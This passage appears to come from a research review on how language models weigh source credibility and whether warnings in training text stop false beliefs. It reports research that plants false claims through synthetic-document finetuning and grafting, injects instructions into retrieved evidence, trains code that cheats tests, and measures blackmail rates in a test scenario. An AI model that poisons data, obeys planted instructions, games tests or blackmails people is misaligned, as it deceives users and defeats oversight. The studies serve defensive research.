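Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6, when one version came from a government agency and the other had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the training also worked on kinds of source it had not covered. However, the method preserves the model's original preferences, good or bad. The researchers also note that deleting duplicates would have worked in their experiment, but copies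 on the real web are harder to identify.

### Training a model to use credibility ratings

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, made an early attempt to train models to use explicit ratings. Their system rates a passage's credibility as high, medium or low (3, 2 or 1). It starts with relevance $R$, lowers this if the passage is old, and then takes the lower of the result and the source's reliability $S$:

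$$\text{credibility} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/t \rfloor,\, 1),\; S\big)$$

$T$ is the passage's age and $t$ is how long news on the question stays current. Suppose a highly relevant article is five weeks old and $t$ is two weeks. The article drops two levels, from 3 to 1, so it gets a low credibility rating however reliable its publisher is. A fresh and relevant article from an unreliable publisher also gets a low rating.

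The training examples used simpler ratings, based only on relevance. The researchers took about 15,000 examples from existing collections of questions and dialogues and rated the accompanying text. They then gave GPT-3.5 the question, the rated text and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the ratings into account. They replaced the original answers with these explanations and finetuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on the result.

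They tested the models on multi-step questions with many irrelevant passages, on news questions with outdated articles, and on a news quiz in which three quarters of the articles were fakes written by language models. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly. "Ordinary finetuning" used matching data without ratings or explanations.

| Training | Treatment of passages | Multi-step questions | Outdated news | Fake news |
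|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No ratings | 16.0 | 43.3 | 17.9 |
| None | Ratings shown | 14.0 | 48.6 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary finetuning | No ratings | 27.0 | 59.2 | 32.9 |
| Ordinary finetuning | Ratings shown | 20.4 | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary finetuning | Low-rated passages discarded | 23.0 | 64.2 | 40.8 |
| Credibility training | Ratings shown | 34.0 | 82.6 | 44.2 |

Showing ratings to a model that hadn't been trained to use them helped little. Credibility training produced the best score on every test, even though the ratings used in training never reflected dates or publishers. Its advantage was large for outdated news but modest for fake news, where ordinary finetuning accounted for much of the gain. Credibility training did better on fake news when it started from Mistral 7B, scoring 61.3%, compared with 31.5% for the standard instruction-following version of Mistral given the same ratings.

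The fake-news ratings were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers had produced the fakes themselves and rated them all as unreliable, while the genuine articles came from reputable sites. Better ratings also helped with the multi-step questions, where the score rose from 34.0% to 62.6% when the researchers gave high ratings to exactly the passages needed. So a model can learn to use ratings, but someone still has to produce good ones.

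### Where the ratings come from

Ge and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets. For outlets the site doesn't cover, a language model searched for their record and summarized it. The team then tried removing pages from poor sources, adding a credibility score to the relevance score when ranking passages, and putting a note about the source beside each passage. They report that using credibility well significantly improved fact-checking.

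*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies a page's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. A low reliability score can therefore outweigh high relevance. A page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.2 scores 0.18, while a page with a relevance of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.9 scores 0.45. If the first page has the only copy of a true quotation, the quotation may never reach the model, which is the same loss that filtering causes in training.

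*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility without human ratings by comparing documents with each other, on the assumption that credible documents tend to agree with other credible documents. Copies of a hoax also agree with each other, so this approach could repeat the mistake that Schuster and colleagues found unless it can tell independent sources from copies. Developers can also restrict the search to a trusted collection, but no such collection can cover every question (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026).

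Rating a whole document is of limited use when it contains both true and false claims. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed good evidence with misleading statements and, in most cases, planted instructions. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train a 4-billion-parameter model to use only the good evidence. Before training, the model answered 84.9% of 325 test questions correctly, but 72.6% of its responses adopted material they shouldn't have. After training, the share of responses that were correct and free of such material rose from 22.5% to 26.5%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under the strict scoring, a misleading phrase in the model's reasoning could count against it even if the final answer was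 right.

An earlier pilot by the same team suggests why this is difficult. The model separated good information from outdated or badly formatted text every time. When the unwanted material was unsafe, however, it used only the good information in 30% of cases and rejected everything, including the good information, in 55%. A model with 9 billion parameters rejected everything in 70%. The team suspects that safety training causes this. A false article needn't look unsafe, so these figures may not apply to hoaxes.

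### Whether a rating should change the answer

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, question whether source ratings should affect a verdict, because ratings can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker might change them. They want the content of the evidence to decide the verdict, and ratings to affect only how confident the model is and whether it searches for more evidence.

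They tested this rule on 1,584 claims by swapping "high" and "low" ratings without changing the evidence or the source names. Confidence and requests for more evidence each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4 to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and 16 to 50% of those from Veri-R1, a model trained specifically to check claims. Most changes were to or from "not enough information", though some were complete reversals.

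The rule itself is debatable. One test claim was that mourners had not practised social distancing at the funeral of John Lewis, the civil rights leader. A Facebook page contradicted the claim, and when the page's reliability rating rose from low to high, the model switched from accepting the claim to rejecting it. Su and colleagues count this as a failure, although the claim was false and the model's new answer was correct. When sources disagree, it is hard to see how a model could choose between them without letting reliability affect its verdict.

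Other results are harder to defend. In one finetuned model, 74% of the reversals happened when the swap lowered every high rating together, a change that gives no reason to switch from "true" to "false". Reinforcement learning also increased how often the larger Qwen3 model changed its verdict after the swap, from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, even though ratings were not part of the reward. Every training claim with a low-rated source was false, so the model may have learned to use low ratings as a shortcut for judging claims false.

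As a remedy, Su and colleagues trained models on each claim twice, swapping the ratings the second time but keeping the correct verdict the same. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the number of verdicts that changed with the ratings by 7 to 35% in four of six settings. It had no detectable effect in a model with 8 billion. The training teaches a model not to let ratings change its verdict, which is nearly the opposite of what Pan and colleagues taught. It makes most sense where ratings are untrustworthy or the sources agree.

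### Chatbots with web access

Commercial chatbots now weigh sources whenever they search the web. An early audit, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and linked the rise to the chatbots' adoption of live search.

Newer chatbots did fairly well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The US broadcaster worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and on average they debunked the story about three quarters of the time. The questions and scoring differed from the 2025 audit, so the two results don't measure a trend. Some answers assessed the source explicitly. ChatGPT, for instance, noted that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed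 to come from Chinese state media. But a model that trusts good sources can be misled if it can't tell when someone is impersonating one. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video imitating the magazine.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether publishing a correction changes what chatbots say. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing the fact check, then again once it was online. The charity published results for the first five months that August. It listed 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and 6 from afterwards. The same mistake by several models can count as one error.

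Some models clearly used the corrections. Grok cited Full Fact when it changed its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model did the same for an invented confrontation in Parliament. But five of the six later entries were errors that had persisted. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. The third Gemini model and Grok, which had made the same mistake at first, now used the fact check and answered correctly. The sixth entry was a new error by Grok, which withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

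Full Fact doesn't give the number of claims it tested, so the counts can't be turned into error rates. The test also had no comparison group of claims without a fact check, so other news coverage or chance might explain some of the improvement. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and reported a handful of clear inconsistencies. Most of the 39 errors concerned pictures or videos, so they may reflect trouble identifying images as much as poor judgement of sources. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI also objected to the channel, and said the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

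One of the errors was clearly about sources. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited fake news articles as evidence.

### What the model already believes

The main objection to this view is that a model's existing beliefs affect which sources it credits. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts in their experiment because earlier studies had found that models favour passages that match what they learned in training. Pan and colleagues warn that an outdated article may seem more credible to a model than a current one because it matches the model's old training text. A model that already believed the demolition theory might credit AE911Truth over NIST, so weighing sources when the model answers can't entirely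 make up for bad training text.

Defenders can reply that prior knowledge is evidence too, and that a reader should be slow to give up a well-supported belief. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of only 0.05, then reads it in a source that is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 0.32, and a second, independent source of the same quality should raise it to 0.81. So a false belief should delay correction but not prevent it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that good evidence for an answer increased confidence in it for every model and dataset tested, which is some evidence that models update in the right direction. But the calculation works only if a model can recognize independent sources, and the repetition experiments suggest that many can't reliably do this.

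Training can also change how much a model relies on its memory. Models that search repeatedly while reasoning often fill gaps from memory when a search returns too little. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had such models write out what they remembered separately from what they had retrieved, and rewarded them for correctly stating which of the two their answers used. In a model with 3 billion parameters, reasoning lacked support in the retrieved text in about 4% of cases, compared with 16% under an earlier training method. Average accuracy on seven tests was 41.4%, compared with 38.6% for the best alternative.

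In that experiment the documents came from Wikipedia, so a model that relied on them would seldom go wrong. On the open web, the same habit could make a model easier to fool. *TrustMargin* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that poor search results will override a correct memory, and proposes a way to choose between search results and memory without further training.

A good test would have to measure both how often a model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't. A model that had merely become easier to persuade would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that lists source reliability as its first open question, suggests asking the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, and too little evidence to decide.

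## Do warnings in training text stop a model from believing it?

When a prompt includes an article and a notice that the article is false, a model can usually take the notice into account. The case for labelling training text depends on such notices also working in training. In finetuning experiments, they have mostly failed to stop models from believing the text, though under a few conditions a model did learn from false text without believing it.

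### Planting a claim with 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues tested warnings as part of an effort to plant false beliefs in language models. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news reports, then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been post-trained, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model trained on about 20 million tokens about a single claim.

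They did this for 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
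| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Models usually came to believe a claim after finetuning on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents increased belief most for the egregious claims. The probability a model gave a claim before finetuning predicted fairly well how firmly it would hold that claim afterward, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most tests.

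Reasoning rarely led models to reject a planted claim. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering, its belief hardly changed, and it reversed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. If a warning fails in training, the model may not correct the error later by reasoning.

### Whether the source looks credible

Slocum and colleagues tested whether documents that cite reputable sources, such as Oxford, teach a model a claim better than documents that cite nobody. They rewrote their finished documents in three versions. In the first, every person and institution was real and well known. In the second, they were all invented but believable. The third had no names, affiliations or other signs of authority. The model came to believe the claims about equally in each case.

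Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests. But it's hard to say what caused the drop, because this rewrite changed the documents more and often made them blander, and the test it affected most presents the model with highly technical text.

Two other features mattered much more: whether the details of the false world were consistent across documents, and how directly the documents stated the claim. Looking genuine mattered little. Before finetuning, Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

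These results suggest that an obscure or amateurish publisher does little to reduce a model's belief in a claim if thousands of documents repeat it consistently. They don't rule out that models can learn to trust some sources over others, because none of the people or institutions had a track record in the finetuning data and none of the planted documents disagreed with each other.

### Telling the model that a document is false

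The researchers then put explicit warnings on the documents. The shortest described the document as synthetic and inserted into training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third, meant to be hard to overlook, labeled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

| Change to the training text | Effect on belief |
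|---|---|
| Short warning on each document | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Longer warning listing the false parts | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Warning inside chats between a user and an assistant | Lower for egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend, on each document | None for egregious claims; otherwise lower, mainly on the hardest test |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No belief at any grade |

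The warnings were clear enough for the model to recognize. When the researchers showed it the marked documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily spotted the disclaimer and said the documents were false. Either it didn't use this ability during training, or it did and adopted the claims anyway. The researchers can't determine which from this experiment.

For the last row, the researchers trained on chats instead of documents. Each chat began with an instruction that set out the false account, labeled it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, it did not believe the claims. The chat format alone did not prevent belief, since training on chats with an ordinary warning still made the model believe the plausible claims as much as before.

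Slocum and colleagues explain this by role-play. They suggest that when the model has been told to pretend, training changes whatever part of it handles playing a character and leaves its usual truthful answers alone. A warning on a document gives the model no character to play, so training changes the answers it gives outside role-play.

Work on behaviour gives some support for this. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) finetuned models with a fixed message in front of every example, then tested them with other messages. One of the trained behaviours was working the word "goblin" into every answer. The behaviour spread less to other settings when the training message evoked a persona further from the model's default, as measured from its activations. Pretending that a falsehood is true is presumably further from an assistant's default than reading a document with a disclaimer.

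But the pretending model may also have had less to learn. The instruction contained the whole false account, so the model could predict the assistant's replies from the instruction without storing the account in its weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarized the false account and didn't stop the model from believing plausible claims. Still, post-training teaches models to follow instructions in chats, so they may rely on an instruction in a chat much more than on a preamble to a document.

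Even where pretending works, it may hide the claim without preventing the model from learning it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applies the same method to bad behaviour by instructing models to misbehave in training. For instance, when training on code that cheats by passing only the given test, the developer adds a request for that kind of code. The developer hopes the model will then cheat only on request.

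A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them to be malicious. The models very rarely misbehaved by default, but telling them "You are evil" readily brought the misbehaviour back, and telling them that they wrote *secure* code did so to some degree. A false claim learned under an instruction to pretend might come back just as easily, though Slocum and colleagues tested models trained this way only with the instruction removed.

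### Negation Neglect

Penman reports in *Epistemic Goggles* (2026) that Mayne and colleagues (2026) studied the failure of warnings more systematically and named it Negation Neglect. In one case Penman describes, they trained a model on 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document had strongly worded warnings before and after it that none of this had happened, but the model still came to believe that he had won.

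Penman also reports that the effect extended to behaviour. A model finetuned on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopted the misconduct nearly as often as one finetuned on the same examples without the label.

Penman repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, using the Sheeran documents and another of the team's cases, an invented dentist in Portland. Two more sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented entities, each described in one paragraph and five paraphrases of it. A judge counted an answer as resisting the claim only if it was coherent and treated the content as false. An answer that gave opening hours for the dentist's practice, for example, counted as belief.

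Models trained on documents marked with notices gave a resisting answer only about 9% of the time, averaged over the four sets. Models trained on unmarked documents gave one 15% of the time, so the notices provided no measurable protection.

### Editing the gradient

Penman's remedy leaves the text alone and changes what training does with it. The main model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a *LoRA adapter*, a pair of small matrices $A$ and $B$ attached to each of many large weight matrices. An input $x$ to a layer with weights $W_0$ then gives the output

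$$W_0x + BAx.$$

Penman adds a module, which he calls Goggles, with a small network for every adapted layer. When the model trains on a false document, which carries no warning, the module works as follows:

1. The training program computes the ordinary gradient $g$ for the document.
2. For each token, the network takes in the numbers entering the adapter, the gradient arriving at the adapter's output, and what the adapter currently contributes.
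3. From these it computes a correction $r$, averaged over all the tokens in the document.
4. The program updates the adapter with the sum of the two.

If $\phi_k$ is the adapter after $k$ steps and Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes, then

$$\phi_k = \mathrm{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + r_k).$$

After training, the developer removes the module. This leaves an ordinary adapter whose weights should lead the model to treat the document's content as fiction.

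The module learns to make these corrections through two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new adapter trains on false documents while the module corrects the adapter's gradients. In the outer loop, the program asks the resulting model questions, compares its answers with a teacher's, and adjusts the module so that future adapters will bring the model's answers closer to the teacher's.

The teacher is the original model. Besides the question, its prompt contains a statement that the document is fictional, the corresponding real fact, a paragraph from the document, and an instruction to answer as if from memory. For example, when asked about an invented material, it answers that Crysolene-7 is a fictional polymer, gives the claimed strength, and adds that neither the polymer nor its supposed discoverer exists. The student, which is the model with the adapter, has to give similar answers without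 this extra information.

The outer loop minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[D_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda D_{\text{other}}(\phi_s)\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the module's parameters and $\phi_s$ is the adapter after a short stretch $s$ of inner training. $D_{\text{claim}}$ measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's on questions about the false documents. $D_{\text{other}}$ does the same for unrelated questions, where the student should answer as the original model would, and $\lambda$ is 1. Without the second term, the module might teach the model to call everything fictional.

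Penman used about 40,000 documents on roughly 4,000 subjects, along with four of Mayne and colleagues' six cases. Tracing the effect of every correction through a whole inner run would take too much memory, so the program replays only two stretches of three steps from every 20. The inner runs start short and gradually grow to at most 300 steps. When Penman tried longer runs from the start, the module's training broke down.

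### How well it works

The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the content as false. Penman trained one version of the module to treat documents as fiction, and the other to treat them as test material that the research organization Redwood Research had planted to see whether a model would absorb it.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
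| Unmarked documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents marked as false | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Module, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Module, "planted test" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | – | – |

Penman's main figure for the module is 91%, which matches the average over both versions. The "fictional" version alone averages 88%. Scores on two tests of general ability were no worse than the original model's.

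The last row shows that this result doesn't require the module. *In-context distillation* trains a student model, which isn't given a certain text, to match the answers of a teacher model that is. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses a simple form of it to teach new facts. A frozen copy of the model predicts the next sentence of a document with the earlier sentences in its context, and the student learns to make the same prediction without them. The student learns to match the teacher's answers whether they are true or false. Penman's teacher had the warning in its context, so the student learned to reject the claim.

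*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that distillation teaches a document's content less well when the student trains on its own answers. This method was least efficient when the document contained the most information the student couldn't have guessed. A student with no information about Crysolene-7 is unlikely to write that it is fictional, so it needs to learn from the teacher's answers, which Penman's training used.

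Distillation needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject. Penman didn't run it on the 74 invented novelists and other entities because that would have taken about 1,000 more questions. The module needs a lot of computing up front, around 190 GPU-hours on H100 chips, but then works on new documents without a teacher. Distillation is probably the better choice for neutralizing one well-known hoax, while the module makes more sense for thousands of them.

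Penman also says that the effect persists under further training that pushes the model back towards the claim. In the Sheeran and dentist runs, the model kept rejecting the claim through 656 steps, more than twice the length of the longest run used to train the module, while models trained without the module gradually came to believe it. However, the module stayed on for every false document in those runs, so they don't show whether the model would keep rejecting the claim if it were later trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, for example by another developer finetuning it.

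A developer would need to train a new module for each model, adapter configuration and way of regarding the documents. Penman tested the module only with adapters on an 8-billion-parameter model. He warns that the effect can disappear if the learning rate is lower than it was when the module was trained, though the long runs used a tenth of that rate and still worked. The module also produced adapters with abnormally large weight changes, which a simple cap fixed without obvious harm.

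The scores also depend on direct questions, which are a weak test of belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, had models play a game in which they used their answers about capital cities to choose a card. Some false facts seemed to have had no effect when the researchers asked about them directly, but they still shifted the models' choices towards the false answer. A model could likewise call Sheeran's victory fictional and still be influenced by it in a related task.

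### What happens to true facts nearby

A warning would do more harm than good if it taught a model to treat everything about the 2024 Olympics as fiction. Penman therefore wrote neutral questions about the real facts surrounding each false claim and asked them again after training on the novelists and other invented entities.

The measured drift in this knowledge was 0.003 with ordinary finetuning and about the same, 0.007, with the "fictional" module. The "planted test" module caused a drift of 0.033, all of it on questions about whether something was real. Late in the Sheeran and dentist runs, the model never mentioned Redwood on neutral questions. When it rejected a claim about the dentist, it named Redwood as the source 79% of the time, compared with 10% for the mixed questions about Sheeran. So a model can learn where a document came from and mention it mainly when it's relevant.

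By contrast, ordinary training on false text may weaken a model's distinction between true and false statements, even on unrelated topics. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3 models three egregious falsehoods, then applied a probe to 40 simple, unrelated statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average scores for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Finetuning on travel bookings or ordinary assistant chats left the gap at 0.88 or 0.89. But finetuning on mathematics also reduced it, to 0.75, so some of the drop may come simply from training on an unusual kind of text.

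Penman's neutral questions concern facts that the model knew before it saw the false documents. They don't test whether it can learn a *new* true fact from a false document, as it would need to do with a true quotation in the AE911Truth article. The module would probably make this harder, because it treats everything in a document the same way. The teacher called the polymer, the scientist and her institute fictional, and a module trained on such answers might also treat NIST's measurement of free fall as fictional.

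A teacher could instead explain that the article quotes NIST accurately but draws a false conclusion. The student should be able to learn that answer through distillation, since it can learn any answer the teacher gives. But someone would first have to give the teacher the right judgement about each part of the article.

### Why reading a warning differs from learning from it

Penman suggests that the size of the warning may be part of the problem. A 30-token notice on a 500-token document makes up 6% of the text. If the notice is similar on every document, the model will soon predict it almost perfectly, and it will add very little to the loss. The stories about Sheeran's training, meanwhile, keep providing new details to learn. But the longer and more striking warnings that Slocum and colleagues tried did not work noticeably better, which suggests that size is not the main problem.

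The model never has to act on the warning to predict the documents. It could store what they say as the content of false documents or as facts about Sheeran, and either would lower the loss. Penman reports Mayne and colleagues' finding that a solution of the first kind exists but is unstable, and further finetuning tends to move the model away from it. The model seems to store the claim as a fact more readily, much as people can remember a rumour and forget being told it was false.

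When a model reads a warning in its prompt, it can apply the warning to the claim as it writes an answer. Training on the same text doesn't make the model write out what the warning implies about the claim. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared learning from the prompt with finetuning, using facts the models couldn't already have known. Models often generalized surprisingly narrowly from finetuning, and could generalize better from the prompt. Having a model draw inferences from the text in its prompt and adding them to the finetuning data helped narrow the gap.

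Distillation works in much the same way, because it turns the warning into answers and trains the model on them. The module also learned its corrections from such answers. These successes therefore fit the idea that a model learns to reject a claim mainly by training on answers that reject it, and that a warning in the text is a poor substitute. They don't rule out the role-play explanation, since a model trained to talk about fiction might also be using a different persona from the one it uses to state facts.

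This suggests that labels should spell out what follows from the warning. Instead of a banner calling the AE911Truth article unreliable, a developer could add several passages saying that NIST measured 2.25 seconds of free fall, that buckled columns explain it, and that the article is wrong to infer explosives. This would be similar to adding a reliable article on the same subject.

### Compared with the tag experiment

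In experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, random tags had a small effect on what models learned. Slocum and colleagues found that explicitly stating that a document was false had almost no effect on whether models came to believe its plausible claims. The rest of the training data may explain the difference. The tags had no meaning of their own, but the training answers repeatedly showed which tag to believe, whereas nothing else in the training data supported the plain-English warnings.

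The two teams also measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared how much a model learned under one tag and under another, so even a small difference would show. Slocum and colleagues measured belief after 40,000 documents, by which time a small difference could have disappeared. Suppose a warning halved the effect of each document. The 40,000 marked documents would then have the effect of 20,000 unmarked ones, still twice the 10,000 that were usually enough to make a model believe the more plausible claims. Belief in the egregious claims keeps rising with extra documents, so only those claims would show much of a drop, and they are the ones for which the warnings worked.

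This can't be the full explanation either. In the hardest of Slocum and colleagues' tests, a model reads the true and false accounts in full and picks the more likely one. Scores on this test were still rising beyond 10,000 documents, so if warnings had made the model discount the documents heavily, the test should have shown it for plausible claims too. Penman's warnings also failed when the model trained for 20 steps on only six short texts per entity, although the learning rate was high and the model had no prior knowledge to weigh against the claims. Repeating the warning experiments with a few hundred or a few thousand documents per claim would show whether warnings have a small effect that larger numbers of documents hide.

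### Whether the results hold for pretraining

Finetuning on tens of thousands of documents about one claim is very different from pretraining. Half the documents in Slocum and colleagues' mixture asserted the false claim, a far larger share than a real hoax has in pretraining data. Llama was also trained on the false documents after its post-training, whereas pretraining normally comes first.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, show that this order matters. They were looking for better ways to plant beliefs and behaviours, so their results concern warnings only indirectly. They compared finetuning a finished model with a method they call *grafting*, which trains on the synthetic documents before post-training and then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished model:

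$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{finished}} + \Delta_{\text{documents}}.$$

Finetuning the finished model made it more likely to rate made-up things as real, even when the documents never mentioned them. The researchers asked Qwen3-14B whether made-up drugs, companies and AI systems were real. Before finetuning, the model gave "real" an average probability of 5.5%. After finetuning on documents about unrelated subjects, the average rose to 59%, compared with 23% for the grafted model. The finetuned model also gave a 55% probability that Harry Potter was real, up from 1%.

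They also trained a model on the synthetic documents before post-training, which is the proper order. This model believed in the entities from the documents as strongly as the others did, at 94 to 95%. But its belief in unrelated made-up entities was only 5 points higher than in a comparison model trained without the synthetic documents. So synthetic documents can plant beliefs without finetuning a finished model, but much of the general credulity depends on that finetuning.

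On five false claims from Mayne and colleagues' work, including Sheeran's victory, grafted models gave the false answer 82% of the time, compared with 93% for finetuned models and 10% for the untouched model. So warnings probably don't fail only because finetuning makes a finished model gullible. They could still work somewhat better in pretraining, since a model that treats Harry Potter as a real person is a poor test of whether disclaimers work.

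Labels may also affect when a model brings up a claim more than whether the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues put a short, meaningless marker in front of every synthetic document in their main experiments and didn't train the model to predict the marker. It made the model less likely to mention the planted claim in unrelated conversations, but had little effect on the model's belief when asked. Nutter and colleagues found that a marker of this kind cut a finetuned model's belief in unrelated made-up entities from 59% to 28%, though it also weakened the behaviour they were trying to teach. A label on the AE911Truth article might therefore keep a model from bringing up the demolition theory unprompted without making it reject the theory.

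Later training can weaken what a model learned from documents, which might reduce its belief in false claims but would also weaken the effect of warnings. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on training models, between pretraining and post-training, on documents written to shape their values. Some effects lasted through reinforcement learning, and others disappeared when models learned to reason. In one case that Nutter and colleagues examined, a 120-billion-parameter model trained on such documents never used blackmail in a test scenario, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. After the first stage of post-training, the rates were 31.5% and 37%, respectively.

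*Safety Pretraining* comes closest to using warnings in actual pretraining. It places a special token at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages. A warning spread through a text is harder for the model to ignore than a notice at the top, and the developers expected the token to help the model represent safe and unsafe text differently. But a model steered away from harmful writing can still believe a claim that it avoids stating.

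## Does false text differ from true text in ways that training detects?

If warnings in training text have so little effect, a model needs some other sign that a text is false. The usual argument is that it will find one because true accounts agree with each other, while mistakes vary. For example, people who know when a bridge opened all give the same year, but wrong answers are spread over many years, so no single wrong year appears very often.

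Suppose 40 of 100 documents give the right year and the other 60 are split evenly between six wrong years. Each wrong year then appears 10 times, so the right year is four times as common as any of them. A model that copied these frequencies and always gave its most probable answer would give the right year, even though most of its training text was wrong. If all 60 wrong documents gave the same year, the model would give that year instead.

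*Transcendence* (2024) demonstrates the first case with chess. Models trained only on games by players up to a certain rating could play better than any of those players. Choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a majority vote of the players, which removes the mistakes they don't share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) points out that this works only if the players' errors are uncorrelated.

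This argument holds even if training doesn't favour the truth. The model only copies frequencies, and the true answer comes out as the most probable because the errors are scattered across many different answers. A stronger claim is that training gives the truth *more* probability than its frequency warrants, perhaps because one rule that produces all the right answers is easier to learn than a long list of unrelated mistakes.

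### One right solution and one wrong one

Konstantin Krestnikov tests the stronger claim in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (heavily revised in November 2026). He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, including multi-step arithmetic and equations. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solution contained a random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

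Researchers usually score such experiments pairwise, by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the right solution than to one particular wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. Suppose half the solutions are right and the other half are split equally between two forms of error. A model that only copies frequencies gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.25, so it passes every comparison without any bias toward the truth. With ten equally common forms of error, each wrong solution gets 0.05, which makes the apparent preference for truth even larger.

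He therefore compares the right solution with every wrong one that his error generator could have produced:

$$S = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}$$

Here $S$ is the right solution's share, $p_0$ is the probability the model gives it, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong solutions. In the example the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 50%. A model that copies frequencies scores 50% no matter how many forms the error can take. This matters even though each problem appeared with only one wrong solution, because a model that hasn't memorized that solution will spread its probability over many possible errors.

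| Parameters | Random slips, pairwise score | Random slips, share | False rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The pairwise score suggests a strong preference for the truth at every model size. The share of probability given to the right solution shows a preference only in the largest model, where it was 59.0%, nine points above that solution's frequency. On a second set of problems with a different error generator, the share was 59.4% at the same size, and the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

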